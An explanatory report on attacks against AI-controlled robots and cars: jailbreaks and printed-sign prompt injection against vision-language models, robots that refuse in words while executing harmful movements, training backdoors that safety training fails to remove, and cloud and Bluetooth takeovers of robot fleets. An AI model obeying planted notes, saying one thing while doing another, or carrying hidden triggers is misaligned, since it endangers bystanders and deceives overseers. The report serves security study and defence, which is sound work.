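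Some cases seem to fit two rows. If a saboteur trains a model to misbehave whenever it encounters a certain phrase, then later puts that phrase on a poster, the attack looks like prompt injection. Liu and colleagues classify an attack by the first boundary the attacker crosses, so this one counts as a training attack. The distinction is useful in practice because teaching the robot not to follow posters would leave the planted behaviour in place, and another input could still trigger it.

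The same rule separates prompt injection from the adversarial patterns that fool perception without words. Those patterns can make the software misread a sign, whereas in prompt injection the software reads the sign correctly but wrongly obeys it, because of a fault in how it decides who may give orders.

Robots in public have difficulty deciding whether an instruction is an attack, because that depends on whether the speaker has authority over the particular action. A robot cannot determine this from the words alone. For example, a customer is allowed to tell a delivery robot to open its lid, but a passer-by is not.

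### Persuading a robot to do harm

In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024), Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues tried to get three systems to ignore their safety training. One was Dolphins, a self-driving model from Nvidia, which they tested on short videos of streets. The others were a wheeled Clearpath Jackal robot with GPT-4o as its planner and the Unitree Go2, which they could reach only by voice. The systems refused direct requests for harm. When the researchers used an automated search for more persuasive requests, the success rate often reached 100%.

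In *BadRobot*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested two real robot arms with GPT-4-turbo as the planner. The arms carried out harmful commands in 68.6% of trials on average, with 35 trials for each method of persuasion. When the researchers simply asked, the arms complied in eight of 35 trials (22.9%). With so few trials, the true rate for plain requests could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 10% to 40%. The models could also refuse a request that named the harm and then accept a neutral description of the same movement.

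All these models are now several generations old. The experiments show that safety training for conversation did not protect the robots of 2024, but they did not test today's robots.

Persuasion also matters less when the user has other means of control, because an owner who can steer a robot dog with a joystick has no need to persuade it. The risk is greater when people can talk to a machine but not otherwise operate it, as with passengers in a robotaxi or visitors talking to a hospital robot.

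### Refusing in words and acting anyway

In the systems that Zhang and colleagues examined, the model's reply contained words for the person and, separately, movements for the robot's controller. Given a harmful request, a model sometimes apologized in the words but still included the requested movement, so the person would hear a refusal while the arm carried out the request.

Here the refusal and the action are in the same reply. Sun, Leet and colleagues measured a different failure, in which models refused in a chat but complied when they controlled a robot.

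Zhang and colleagues score the two parts separately. S_L is 1 if the words are safe and 0 if they are not, and S_A does the same for the action. The reply as a whole is safe only if

S_L × S_A = 1.

A robot that apologizes while making a harmful movement scores 1 × 0 = 0, but a tester who looked only at its words would record a success. The researchers suggest that this gap between words and movements arises partly because safety training consists mostly of ordinary language, while robot commands look more like computer code.

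One possible fix is to block a robot's movement whenever it contradicts the model's words. Zhang and colleagues tried such a check on LLaVA-1.5, a small open model. The check reduced the share of harmful actions from 36% to 21% for the attack that exploited this mismatch, but only from 60% to 58% for requests that disguised the harm, because the model usually raised no objection for the check to detect.

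### Signs, notes and a flyer

The best-known experiment with signs is in *CHAI* ("command hijacking against embodied AI"), by Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025). They placed a small robotic car behind a vehicle blocking its way. A model used pictures from the car's camera to choose whether to stop or go. The table gives the share of cases in which it wrongly chose to go.

| Model | No sign | Sign on the vehicle in front | Sign to one side |
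|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% | 92.5% |
| InternVL | 17.4% | 54.3% | 42.1% |

Burbano and colleagues do not say how many trials these percentages are based on. In its explanations, GPT-4o identified the vehicle ahead and the danger of a collision, then treated the sign as evidence that going forward was safe.

They also tested a simulated drone that had to make an emergency landing on one of two roofs. It always chose the safer roof when there was no sign, but chose the hazardous one in 92% of runs when there was a misleading sign.

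Not every sign works. In two early examples, a driving model still stopped for pedestrians on a crossing when someone held up a sign telling it to go. The researchers succeeded after optimising their signs against the model, which takes more skill than writing a sign by hand. The small car also had no other system to overrule the model. A robotaxi with separate collision avoidance would probably have braked for the vehicle in front regardless of the sign.

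In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) studied plainer notes. They photographed a robot arm's table with fruit, vegetables, three baskets and a printed note, and asked models where the arm should put a piece of fruit. The 5,670 trials included some with a harmless greeting on the note, which never caused an error. The attacks succeeded 27.0% of the time with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B.

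These results are less precise than the number of trials suggests. The researchers tested each model on 180 combinations of note, table layout and command, and ran each one ten times with settings that kept the answers nearly constant. The models also only wrote plans, and no robot arm moved.

The study is most useful for its evidence that the attacks work because the models defer to notes even when they recognize them as notes. Ordinary labels never changed the plan, but notes that posed as official instructions succeeded in 57% to 80% of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the owner's command. In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note.

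When the owner gave a more detailed command that spelled out the sorting rule, Gemini's failure rate rose from 21.3% to 41.2%, apparently because an attacker could then present a note as a replacement for the rule.

The security company VicOne demonstrated an attack on a robot dog at CYBERSEC 2026, a conference in Taiwan. It had trained the dog to make a heart shape with its front legs when shown a picture of a smiling woman and to adopt a fighting pose when shown a picture of a boxer. iThome reported in June 2026 that when a researcher held a printed flyer in front of the woman's picture, the dog threw punches instead.

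The demonstration shows that printed words could outweigh a picture in that model. It is weak evidence about robot dogs that customers can buy, because VicOne trained the model itself, sells security for robots and gave no success rate. It is also unclear whether the dog obeyed the flyer. The text was about combat, so the model may have classified the scene as a fight. An instruction to ignore written orders would help if the dog was obeying the flyer, but perhaps not if the model misclassified the scene.

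Liu and colleagues warn that a brief attack can have lasting effects on a robot with long-term memory. If the robot stores a false instruction from a sign, it may follow that instruction long after someone has taken the sign down.

### False warnings

An attacker may only want a robot to stay still. A false notice about a gas leak or a closed path could keep a delivery robot waiting, and a cautious model might be especially easy to stop this way.

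Suppose p is the chance that a warning is true, H is the harm from ignoring a true warning, and D is the cost of a needless stop. The robot should stop whenever

pH > D.

If H is 1,000 times as large as D, the robot should stop when the chance that the warning is true exceeds 0.1%. An attacker can therefore stop the robot with a false warning, as long as the robot estimates that chance at more than 0.1%.

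In Samarakoon and colleagues' study, notes written as safety messages were among the most effective, and one succeeded every time under some conditions. These notes diverted the arm to the wrong basket, so the results do not show how often a false warning would stop a robot.

A stopped robot can block the way, so it can limit the disruption from a false alarm by moving aside before it checks the warning with its other sensors or remote staff. Several false signs along a busy route could still cause a surge of requests to remote staff, like the one during San Francisco's power cut.

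### A harmless instruction in a dangerous room

An attacker can also change what happens when a robot follows its instructions, without altering the instructions themselves. For example, when an owner tells a robot to clear a desk, removing a book is normally harmless, but if the attacker has used the book to prop up a heavy object, the object falls.

Liu, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *EnvTrap*, published in November, turned this idea into a test. For an instruction I and a robot controller π, they looked for two arrangements of the same objects such that

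h(π, I, E_safe) = 0 but h(π, I, E_trap) = 1,

where h is 1 if the outcome is hazardous. This is close to the latent risk that Lu and colleagues measured with pictures, except that here the robot acts. A third arrangement moved the objects about without creating a hazard, to check that the robots were not simply reacting badly to an unfamiliar scene.

In simulation, five controllers caused a hazard in an average of 83.4% of the dangerous arrangements and at most 1.4% of the control arrangements. The robots often made exactly the same movements in the safe and dangerous scenes. On real robots, three of the controllers caused a hazard in 82.4% of 420 trials, compared with 1.2% in the control arrangements.

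People recognised the hazards with 95.7% accuracy on a sample of 30 scenes, so the hazards the robots missed were visible. But the real robots completed the ordinary task safely in only 59% of trials, which suggests that general clumsiness was also a problem. Some hazards, such as dropping a bottle after a shallow grip, depend on how the arm moves as well as on where the objects are.

EnvTrap gives the robot no false instruction, so it is not prompt injection. One of the five controllers, ACT, is not a vision-language-action model, yet it failed about as often as the others. The controllers are vulnerable because they fail to predict what an action will do. Someone could create the same hazard by accident by leaving a room untidy, so this is as much a safety problem as a security one.

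### Triggers planted in training

A backdoor planted in a model during training stays dormant until a particular input appears, such as a phrase, an object or an arrangement of the scene. In *BadVLA* (2025), Zhou and colleagues reported that backdoors they had planted in vision-language-action models worked nearly every time in simulation, with little effect on the models' ordinary performance.

Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a trigger. If the input appears by chance in a fraction r of test scenes, the probability that n independent tests include it at least once is

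1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

If each test has a one-in-a-million chance of including the trigger, 10,000 tests have about a 1% chance of including it at least once. A saboteur can also choose a trigger that would almost never occur by chance.

The saboteur needs access to the training data, or to the model before the robot's maker uses it. This is harder than printing a sign, but robot makers often build on openly available models, and when they download one they also get anything hidden in it. A single altered model could then affect products from several companies.

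### Would better-aligned models solve the problem?

An aligned model here means one that tries to do what its user legitimately wants without harming others. The case for relying on better alignment starts with Samarakoon and colleagues' finding that models noticed the notes and chose to defer to them. Training can reduce such errors of judgement. When the researchers added a short instruction to ignore text in the scene, Gemini's failure rate fell from 29.4% to 0.3%, so the model could already tell its owner's command from a note on the table. The models tested are also well behind the best of December 2026.

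Another argument is that only good judgement can work in public. Burbano and colleagues point out that a household robot could accept orders from a short list of people, but a car in the street has to respond to strangers, including road workers with handwritten signs. A car that ignored all text would be safe from false signs but would miss real ones. In principle, a model could handle both if it understood why a road worker would stop traffic and why nobody would legitimately tell a car to drive into a crowd.

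Making a model more capable does not by itself give it this judgement. The CHAI signs worked better on GPT-4o than on the weaker InternVL, and Burbano and colleagues attribute part of the difference to GPT-4o's superior reading. In the other study, Qwen's low failure rate may partly reflect inattention, because its explanation did not mention the note at all in about 80% of the attacks that failed against it. A later version that reads more carefully could be easier to mislead.

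Even the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol refused harmful requests in chat but not on a robot, so developers would have to train and test models on actions as well as words. Such training can have side effects. When Zhang and colleagues used a model with extra training on physical experience, it resisted disguised requests better but was slightly more vulnerable to the other attacks.

Resisting misuse also conflicts with resisting prompt injection. A robot must sometimes overrule its owner to prevent misuse, yet it must usually follow its owner's instructions over a stranger's to resist injection. But if a bystander shouts "stop, there's a child behind you", the robot should stop at once. No fixed ranking of people gives the right answer every time, so the robot has to consider what an instruction would do as well as who gave it.

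A small failure rate can matter across a fleet. Suppose a model resists misleading signs 99.9% of the time and a fleet passes 1,000 of them a day. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure that day is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. But the robots share a model, so the failures would probably cluster.

Alignment is therefore likely to greatly reduce misuse and prompt injection, provided that developers' training covers the robot's actions and teaches it to read an instruction without automatically obeying it. Alignment is much less effective against planted triggers. *Sleeper Agents* (Anthropic, 2024) found that standard safety training failed to remove triggers from language models and sometimes taught the models to hide them better. Good intentions also do not prevent the accidents in EnvTrap, where the robot did what its owner asked but failed to foresee that something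 would fall.

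## Taking over robots through wireless links, cloud accounts and updates

An attacker who gets into a robot's software can send it commands directly, watch through its cameras or replace the software, all without having to manipulate its sensors or language model. Attackers usually get in through a connection that the robot needs for its ordinary work.

### What each connection takes for granted

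A new household robot needs the Wi-Fi password, so the owner's phone sends it over Bluetooth, a short-range radio link. The robot then joins the local network, where it exchanges video and commands with a phone or handheld controller. It also keeps a connection open to the maker's cloud so the owner can control it from elsewhere. Cars have similar connections, usually through a built-in mobile modem.

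| Connection | Purpose | What a careless design assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Bluetooth | First setup | Anyone close enough is the owner |
| Local Wi-Fi | Video, handheld control, maintenance | Anyone on the network has permission to be there |
| Maker's cloud | Control from a distance, maps, fleet data | Anyone with an account may command any robot |
| Remote-operator link | Advice or driving by staff | Whoever is at the console is an employee doing their job |
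| Software updates | Repairs and new features | Any file that arrives came from the maker |

In most known robot cases, the designers had left out a check on one of these assumptions, and the researchers who found the gap did not have to break strong encryption.

### Having an account and owning the robot

Authentication checks who is making a request, and authorisation checks whether that person is allowed to make it. Suppose Ana and Ben own robot vacuums of the same brand. Ana logs in with her own password and asks the maker's server for the camera picture from Ben's vacuum. Her login is genuine, but the server should still refuse because the vacuum isn't hers.

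The server should carry out command c on robot r for account u only if

A(u) × P(u, r, c) = 1,

where A is 1 if the login is genuine and P is 1 if that account may send that command to that robot. If the server checks only A, every customer can reach every robot. Encrypting the connection doesn't help, because the server itself hands over the data.

In February 2026 the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal found this weakness by accident while trying to steer his new DJI Romo vacuum with a game controller. *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he connected to DJI's servers with his own vacuum's security token. The servers gave him access to nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, including live cameras, microphones and floor plans of strangers' homes.

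DroneXL (2026) traced the problem to the server that passes messages between the vacuums and DJI's cloud. The server checked that a user had logged in but did not limit which machines' messages that user could read. TechSpot put the number of vacuums at about 6,700 and the total number of devices at more than 10,000, which was higher because DJI's portable power stations used the same system.

Azdoufal reported the flaw instead of exploiting it. DJI said it had already been working on a fix, which it released as system updates. According to SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums*, some problems remained at the time, including a way to view video without the security PIN. DJI later paid a researcher a reward, which appears to be the $30,000 that Azdoufal received.

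Shark's vacuums had a similar fault. Each carried a digital certificate to identify itself to the cloud, but the certificate also let it command other vacuums in the same cloud region. A researcher who uses the name tokay0 bought two vacuums for a test and used the certificate from one to control the other. In 24 hours he saw more than 1.5 million Shark serial numbers in one region, and about 674,000 of those devices sent a reply linked to the command feature. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) stresses that nobody had hacked those vacuums. The researcher recorded the flaw as repaired on 20 July 2026. SharkNinja fixed it on its servers, so owners did not have to install anything.

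### From one Unitree robot to the next

On 20 September 2025, the researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth setup of the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids, all made by the Chinese company Unitree. The robots all encrypted their setup messages with the same built-in keys, which Makris had already published. They also did not check the setup data they received, so a person nearby could run any program on them with full control.

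The researchers published only a demonstration that restarted the robot. They warned that a compromised robot could find and take over others within Bluetooth range. Software that spreads this way, without anyone's help, is called a worm.

Makris and Finisterre contacted Unitree in May 2025 and went public after it stopped replying in July. On 29 September, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) called the exploit the first major public one of a commercial humanoid, as far as it knew. Makris was concerned that police in Nottinghamshire, England, had begun testing a Unitree Go2.

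A year later, Olivier Laflamme also found a way to take over the G1 EDU, a version of the humanoid for research and teaching. An app needs the robot's secret key to change its Wi-Fi settings over Bluetooth, and Unitree's cloud could recover that key. According to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), the cloud checked that the request came from a valid Unitree account but not that the robot belonged to that account. The same check was missing in the DJI case. Laflamme combined this flaw with programming errors in the robot to gain full control of the computer that moves it.

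Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, quotes Laflamme as saying that an intruder could spy through the cameras and microphones, alter the movement software, or disable collision detection on a machine weighing about 90 pounds (41 kg). Laflamme also showed the attack spreading from one G1 to another, but the demonstration involved only two robots in one room.

How far such an attack could spread depends mainly on how often robots come near each other. Suppose each compromised robot passes the attack to R others on average. After k rounds the total is

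1 + R + R² + … + Rᵏ.

If R is 2, more than 1,000 robots are compromised after nine rounds, as long as that many are within reach. If R is 0.5, the average total never exceeds two. The first case could apply to humanoids that share a warehouse, and the second would probably apply to a few robots scattered across a city.

Unitree added the ownership check to its cloud in July 2026, before Laflamme published his findings on 27 August. The check stopped the attack as he had demonstrated it, but someone who had an account linked to the robot, or who already had its key, could still exploit the flaws in the robot. Laflamme says Unitree released new robot software on 1 September that reportedly blocks the attack, though he has not tested it. He praised the company's response, which was much better than the one Makris and Finisterre had described.

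An attacker who can go through the cloud doesn't have to be near the robot. The programme for a 2025 congress of CCC, a German hackers' association, describes a talk by Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao, who used a flaw in Unitree's cloud management to take over any G1 connected to the internet. They also used prompt injection against the robot's AI agent to gain full control of its computer, which was possible because the agent had access to software that could run other programs.

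### An open door on the local network

Armed forces and security teams use the Vision 60, a rugged robot dog. *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), an advisory from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes three serious flaws in version 5.5.0 of the robot's app.

The first flaw lets anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi network open its administration page without logging in. That person can watch the camera feeds, steer the robot and operate its emergency stop. The second lets someone with a modified app join an operator's session unnoticed, view the video and partly interact with the robot. The third lets an attacker on the local network disconnect the operator and keep them from regaining control.

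The attacker has to join the network first, so a strong Wi-Fi password offers some protection. An operator who loses the connection also loses any emergency stop that depends on it. Sabouri calculates that a 50 kg robot dog moving at 3 m/s carries 225 joules of energy, about three times as much as the delivery robot considered earlier. INCIBE's advisory of 27 July 2026 stated that no solution had been reported, and Modern Robotics & A.I. quoted the same wording in December.

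Unitree's Go2 has also relied on the local network to keep strangers out. *CVE-2026-27509*, a notice from Croatia's computer emergency team (CERT.hr), describes a flaw in several versions of the robot that lets someone on the same network plant a program in it without logging in. The program remains after a restart and runs when someone presses a particular button on the controller. The owner could therefore trigger it long after the attacker has left.

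### Updates that anyone could write

Manufacturers fix most flaws through software updates, but an attacker who can send a false update can replace all of the robot's software. The robot therefore has to check where an update came from as well as whether it arrived intact.

Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, examined three consumer robots, including the Hypershell X, a powered exoskeleton that helps its wearer walk. The exoskeleton protected its updates only with a 16-bit checksum, a short number calculated from the file. The checksum is a safety measure against accidental corruption, since a randomly corrupted file has roughly a 1-in-65,000 chance (1 in 2¹⁶) of passing. It offers almost no security, because an attacker can calculate the correct checksum for a malicious file.

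A digital signature helps protect updates because only someone with the maker's private key can produce a valid one. But it doesn't help if an attacker gets into the company that signs the updates. In 2020, intruders put malicious code into genuine, signed updates from the US software company SolarWinds, and as many as 18,000 customers installed them.

The second robot, a HOBOT window cleaner, accepted test data through its update service without checking for a signature. It also obeyed Bluetooth movement commands from any device in range, and the datasheet for its radio module lists a range of up to about 70 m. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues warn that an attacker could switch off the suction that holds the machine to the glass. Stopping the motors, normally a cautious response, would make this robot fall.

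### Cars, from the 2015 Jeep to robotaxis

In July 2015, security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee from miles away while Andy Greenberg, a reporter for Wired, was driving it on a motorway near St. Louis. Greenberg knew they would interfere with the car but not how. They turned on the radio and wipers, then disabled the accelerator, and the Jeep slowed to a crawl in traffic. In a car park, they also disabled its brakes.

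Miller and Valasek got into the car through its entertainment system, which accepted connections over the mobile network without authentication. From there they reached the car's internal network, where components acted on messages without checking who had sent them. They estimated that as many as 471,000 vehicles had the flaw. The maker, Fiat Chrysler, recalled 1.4 million vehicles for a software update, and the mobile operator Sprint blocked this route through its network.

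Researchers have continued to find ways to gain this kind of access. In April 2025, researchers at the security company PCAutomotive demonstrated an attack on a 2020 Nissan Leaf that began with its Bluetooth and entertainment system. They could then control parts of the car over the internet, including the steering wheel while the car was moving.

Flaws in carmakers' websites have exposed far more vehicles, but given attackers less control over each one. In 2024 Sam Curry and colleagues found that Kia's dealer website let outsiders obtain a dealer's permissions. They could then locate, unlock and start many recent Kias using only a licence plate number. Later that year Curry and Shubham Shah got into an employee website at Subaru and could do the same to its connected cars in the United States, Canada and Japan. They could also see a year of a car's location history. Neither flaw let anyone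 steer or brake a moving car. Both companies fixed the flaws before the researchers published them.

No hostile takeover of a robotaxi appears to be publicly known as of December 2026, but outsiders have had little chance to look for weaknesses. Researchers can buy a robot vacuum, a Kia or a Unitree robot and take it apart at home, whereas robotaxi companies do not sell their cars. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who founded the robot-security company Alias Robotics, told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree mainly because its robots are available and affordable. A lack of published flaws in robotaxis could therefore reflect good security, a lack of access, or both.

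Robotaxi companies can remove some of the routes that attackers have used in ordinary cars. Miller and Valasek, who went on to work at Cruise, argued in 2018 that a robotaxi doesn't need features such as Bluetooth. Remote staff are harder to remove. Someone with a Waymo remote agent's stolen login could send bad advice, though the car might reject it if its sensors contradicted it. At Tesla, a stolen login might let an attacker drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph. These limits help against an intruder only if the car itself enforces them, because an attacker who controls the operator's console could bypass limits set only there.

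### Thousands of machines at once

The third robot Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues examined was a Hookii lawnmower, which contained the same password as every other Hookii mower. Using that password and an unchanged default login on the company's server, they gained access to 267 connected mowers and confirmed that they could send commands to any of them. Sabouri contrasts Unitree's robots, which share credentials, with Boston Dynamics' robot dog Spot, which has separate keys for each machine, so stealing the keys from one Spot should not give access to another.

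Shared credentials can concentrate harm in rare, large incidents, even when the average number of robots taken over stays the same. Suppose 7,000 robots each have an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of being taken over in a given year. About seven are taken over in a typical year, and more than 15 in only about one year in 400. Now suppose all the robots share one credential, which has a 1-in-1,000 chance of leaking each year and would let an attacker take over the whole fleet. The long-run average is still seven a year, but all 7,000 robots are taken over in the year of a leak and none in almost every other year.

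A company can send staff to accidents spread over a year, but not to 7,000 robots on the same afternoon. A fleet with this shared credential has a 99% chance of going ten years without a leak, so a good record is little help in judging the danger.

An attacker could cause serious disruption just by sending a "stop" command to a whole fleet, without being able to steer the machines. San Francisco's power cut accidentally left Waymo cars standing at junctions across the city, but an attacker could time the stop for rush hour or another emergency. Remote staff might be unable to help if the attacker had also blocked their connection.

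Ransom is another possible motive. In 2018 researchers at the security company IOActive infected SoftBank's Nao and Pepper robots with demonstration malware that disrupted their work and disabled the factory reset. IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026) describes this as the first ransomware attack on robots. A business with a large fleet would lose money for every hour its robots stood still, so an attacker could demand payment without hurting anyone.

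Individual keys for each robot reduce this danger but do not remove it, because an intruder who takes over the maker's cloud could still send commands or updates to the whole fleet. Makers can also repair some flaws fastest in the cloud. SharkNinja protected all its vacuums this way, without changing the machines themselves. An error in a robot's own software usually takes longer to repair, because the update has to reach every machine.

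### Moving cameras and microphones

A compromised robot can do harm while moving normally. Robots carry cameras, microphones and maps into bedrooms, offices and police stations, and people often stop noticing them. An intruder could also send a robot into the next room, while a fixed security camera watches only one area.

Some robots also send data to their makers without being hacked. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) reports that a Unitree G1 kept connections open to servers in China and sent them data without the user being notified or asked for consent. The paper's abstract lists audio, visual and spatial data among the data sent, but its conclusions list battery readings, motion data, motor positions and software status. Elsewhere, the paper describes audio and video surveillance as a capability of the robot.

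There is clearer evidence that the G1 sent data about its own condition than that it sent recordings of people. IEEE Spectrum wrote only that the data could include sound and pictures. Mayoral-Vilches's company sells security for robots, which is a reason to seek independent confirmation. Even motion data may reveal when a building is in use.

The Hookii mower sent its position every 30 seconds without encryption. It also stored hundreds of megabytes of 3D maps of the owner's property. Because it had its own mobile connection, blocking it on the home Wi-Fi would not have taken it offline. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that someone had downloaded about 725 MB from the company's message server over 49 days. They traced the connection only as far as a Slovenian internet provider.

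Spying by an intruder and data collection by the maker need different remedies. A maker can close a security flaw with an update, but an update will not stop collection that the maker intended. To stop that, the owner needs a setting that turns it off or a network that blocks it. A bystander whom a robot films in the street has neither option.

A robot is also a computer on the building's network. Mayoral-Vilches ran an AI agent on Unitree's G1 humanoid to see whether it could attack the company's servers from there. The agent mapped the servers and found certificates and keys that any program on the robot could read. The servers rejected its attempts to connect without credentials, and the researchers did not break in. The report presents this as proof that humanoids can become cyberweapons, but the agent only prepared an attack. The experiment does show why an office should keep a robot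 on a separate network from its confidential files.

### How common the flaws are

On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, launched a database of publicly disclosed weaknesses in robots, drones and the AI software they use. Modern Robotics & A.I. reported the figures from the first analysis of the database, which covers records up to 16 November.

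| Finding | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker can act over a network or from nearby | 897 of 1,134 records of all kinds | 79.1% |
| An attacker can act over a network with no login and no action by the user | 167 of 255 robot records | 65.5% |
| Confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 of 255 robot records | 49.8% |
| Possible serious effects on physical safety | 81 of 255 robot records | 31.8% |

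Only eight of the 1,134 weaknesses required someone to touch the hardware. The others outside the 79.1% presumably required some existing access to the machine's software. In AI software, 90% of weaknesses had a confirmed fix, a far higher share than in robots.

These percentages describe known flaws, so they don't measure the share of robots on the street that strangers could take over. The known flaws also depend on which products researchers choose to examine, and cheap robots with wireless connections are convenient to study. Where no fix is recorded, the maker may have repaired the flaw without announcing it. The safety figure is the group's own judgement of what could happen.

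VicOne, the security company behind the robot dog and flyer demonstration, also helped build the database. A description of the group's "Robotic Hacking Village" on CTFtime, a website that lists hacking competitions, names VicOne researchers as the organisers. The company benefits if customers worry about robot security, but the records are public, so others can check the counts.

### What AI changes for attackers and defenders

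Obscurity used to give robots some protection, because few people understood both their software and hardware. AI tools are weakening that protection. Azdoufal, who only wanted to play with his vacuum, used Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, to work out how it communicated with DJI's servers.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues gave an AI agent the names of three robots but no technical documents. With people guiding it, the agent helped find 38 flaws in about seven hours. The researchers estimated that experts would have needed 33 hours.

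The comparison is rough. The researchers built the agent themselves, and they note that their times are approximate and not from a controlled test. They confirmed most, but not all, of the flaws with working demonstrations. They write in the abstract that such work would previously have taken "months", which is hard to reconcile with their estimate of 33 hours. A separate human team examined the exoskeleton in about five hours and obtained similar results.

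Many of the flaws were also basic, such as missing passwords. IOActive, which contributed to the study, had reported the same kinds of weakness in 2017: services that required no login, unencrypted communication and unsigned updates. Human experts could also find these quickly, so the larger change may be that less specialised people can now find them. The study does not show this, because robot-security specialists supervised the agent. Azdoufal's case is better evidence, though he was already a software engineer.

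Defenders can use the same tools, and makers have some advantages over attackers. They have the original program code, can test a robot before selling it, and can legally examine their own servers. AI is also getting better at finding logic bugs, which make software do the wrong thing without crashing. A server that never checks who owns a robot has this kind of bug. In work Anthropic published on 2 December 2026, its Claude models found 11 of 21 known historical bugs in a codebase without hints. None of the examples that Modern Robotics & A.I. describes involved a robot.

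AI has not yet made repairing flaws as quick as finding them. A small company that could repair and test two flaws a week would need 19 weeks to deal with the 38 found in those seven hours. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tried to contact all three makers. Hypershell, which makes the exoskeleton, replied that it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports or external security research submissions". The researchers withheld the details of the attacks until repairs were available, but someone else with a similar tool could find the same flaws.

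## Safeguards that limit what a mistaken or compromised robot can do

No maker can find every software flaw or foresee every misleading sign, so engineers also limit what a robot can do when something goes wrong. To avoid relying on the most sophisticated component being right, they make it work within limits on speed, distance or permission. A simpler component, which they can test much more thoroughly, sets those limits.

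Military aircraft already use this idea. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out during a hard turn over Arizona, and his F-16 dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. A system fitted to F-16s less than two years earlier detected the coming crash, levelled the wings and pulled the jet up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the rescue to introduce a general method that works whether the main controller is a person or a neural network.

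### The runtime safety layer

A runtime safety layer sits between the software that chooses a movement and the motors that carry it out. In a self-driving car that is following a van, it could work like this:

1. The main software proposes a movement, such as continuing at 15 m/s.
2. The layer reads the car's speed and its distance from the van.
3. It calculates whether the car could still avoid a collision after making that movement.
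4. If so, it passes the command on unchanged. If not, it substitutes a safer one, such as braking.
5. It repeats the check many times a second with new measurements.

Step 3 has to take into account what will happen next, because the layer must act while harm can still be avoided. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer stop in time.

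Training a model to behave well makes it less likely to propose dangerous actions. A runtime safety layer limits the effect of any dangerous actions the model still proposes, and it applies the same check whether the cause was poor training, a misleading sign or a software fault. Engineers don't have to verify the layer again each time they change the model, which is useful for cars that receive frequent updates.

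Hobbs and colleagues caution that the layer is no substitute for some confidence in the main controller. It also enforces only the limits that someone has written into it.

### A formula for following distance

For cars, the best-known set of written limits is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed at the driving-technology company Mobileye. Its aim is that a self-driving car should never cause a collision, although other drivers may still run into it. The simplest rule is to stay far enough behind the car in front to stop if it brakes hard. The minimum distance is

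d = [ v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_r) − v_f² / (2 b_f) ]₊

where

- d is the gap between the front of the rear car and the back of the front car;
- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars;
- ρ is the rear car's response time;
- a is the most that the rear car might accelerate during that time;
- b_r is the least braking that the rear car will then apply;
- b_f is the hardest braking that it expects from the front car;
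- [ ]₊ means that a negative result counts as zero.

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds, and the third is its braking distance. The last term subtracts the distance the front car covers while stopping.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h). The rear car responds in 0.5 seconds, might accelerate at 2 m/s² during that time and then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at up to 8 m/s². The distance is

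7.5 + 0.25 + 16²/8 − 15²/16 = 7.5 + 0.25 + 32 − 14.06 ≈ 25.7 m,

or about 1.7 seconds of travel. If the gap falls below this, the rear car has to start braking within its response time and continue until the gap is safe again or it has stopped.

More than half of the 25.7 m comes from assuming that the front car can brake twice as hard as the rear one. If both braked at 4 m/s², a gap of 11.6 m would be enough. If the front car braked at 10 m/s², the rear car would need 28.5 m, so the cars could collide if the gap were only 25.7 m.

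A developer could assume that the front car might stop instantly, which would require a gap of almost 40 m. That gap would be safer, but in busy traffic other drivers would keep moving into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set these values, because the values determine what every driver may assume about the others.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally proves the rule for cars travelling in the same direction and a similar rule for cars heading towards each other. The proofs apply only if the assumptions about braking and response time hold. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model, adds that the required responses can be harsh, which reduces comfort and fuel economy.

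### Control barrier functions

A robot arm can approach a person from many directions, so a formula for one lane of traffic is not enough. A control barrier function gives each physical state x a safety margin h(x), which is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of danger. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, show that the robot stays safe if every command satisfies a condition whose simplest form is

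ḣ(x) ≥ −α h(x),

where ḣ is the rate at which the margin changes and α is a positive constant. In plain words, the margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but it has to shrink more and more slowly as it approaches zero.

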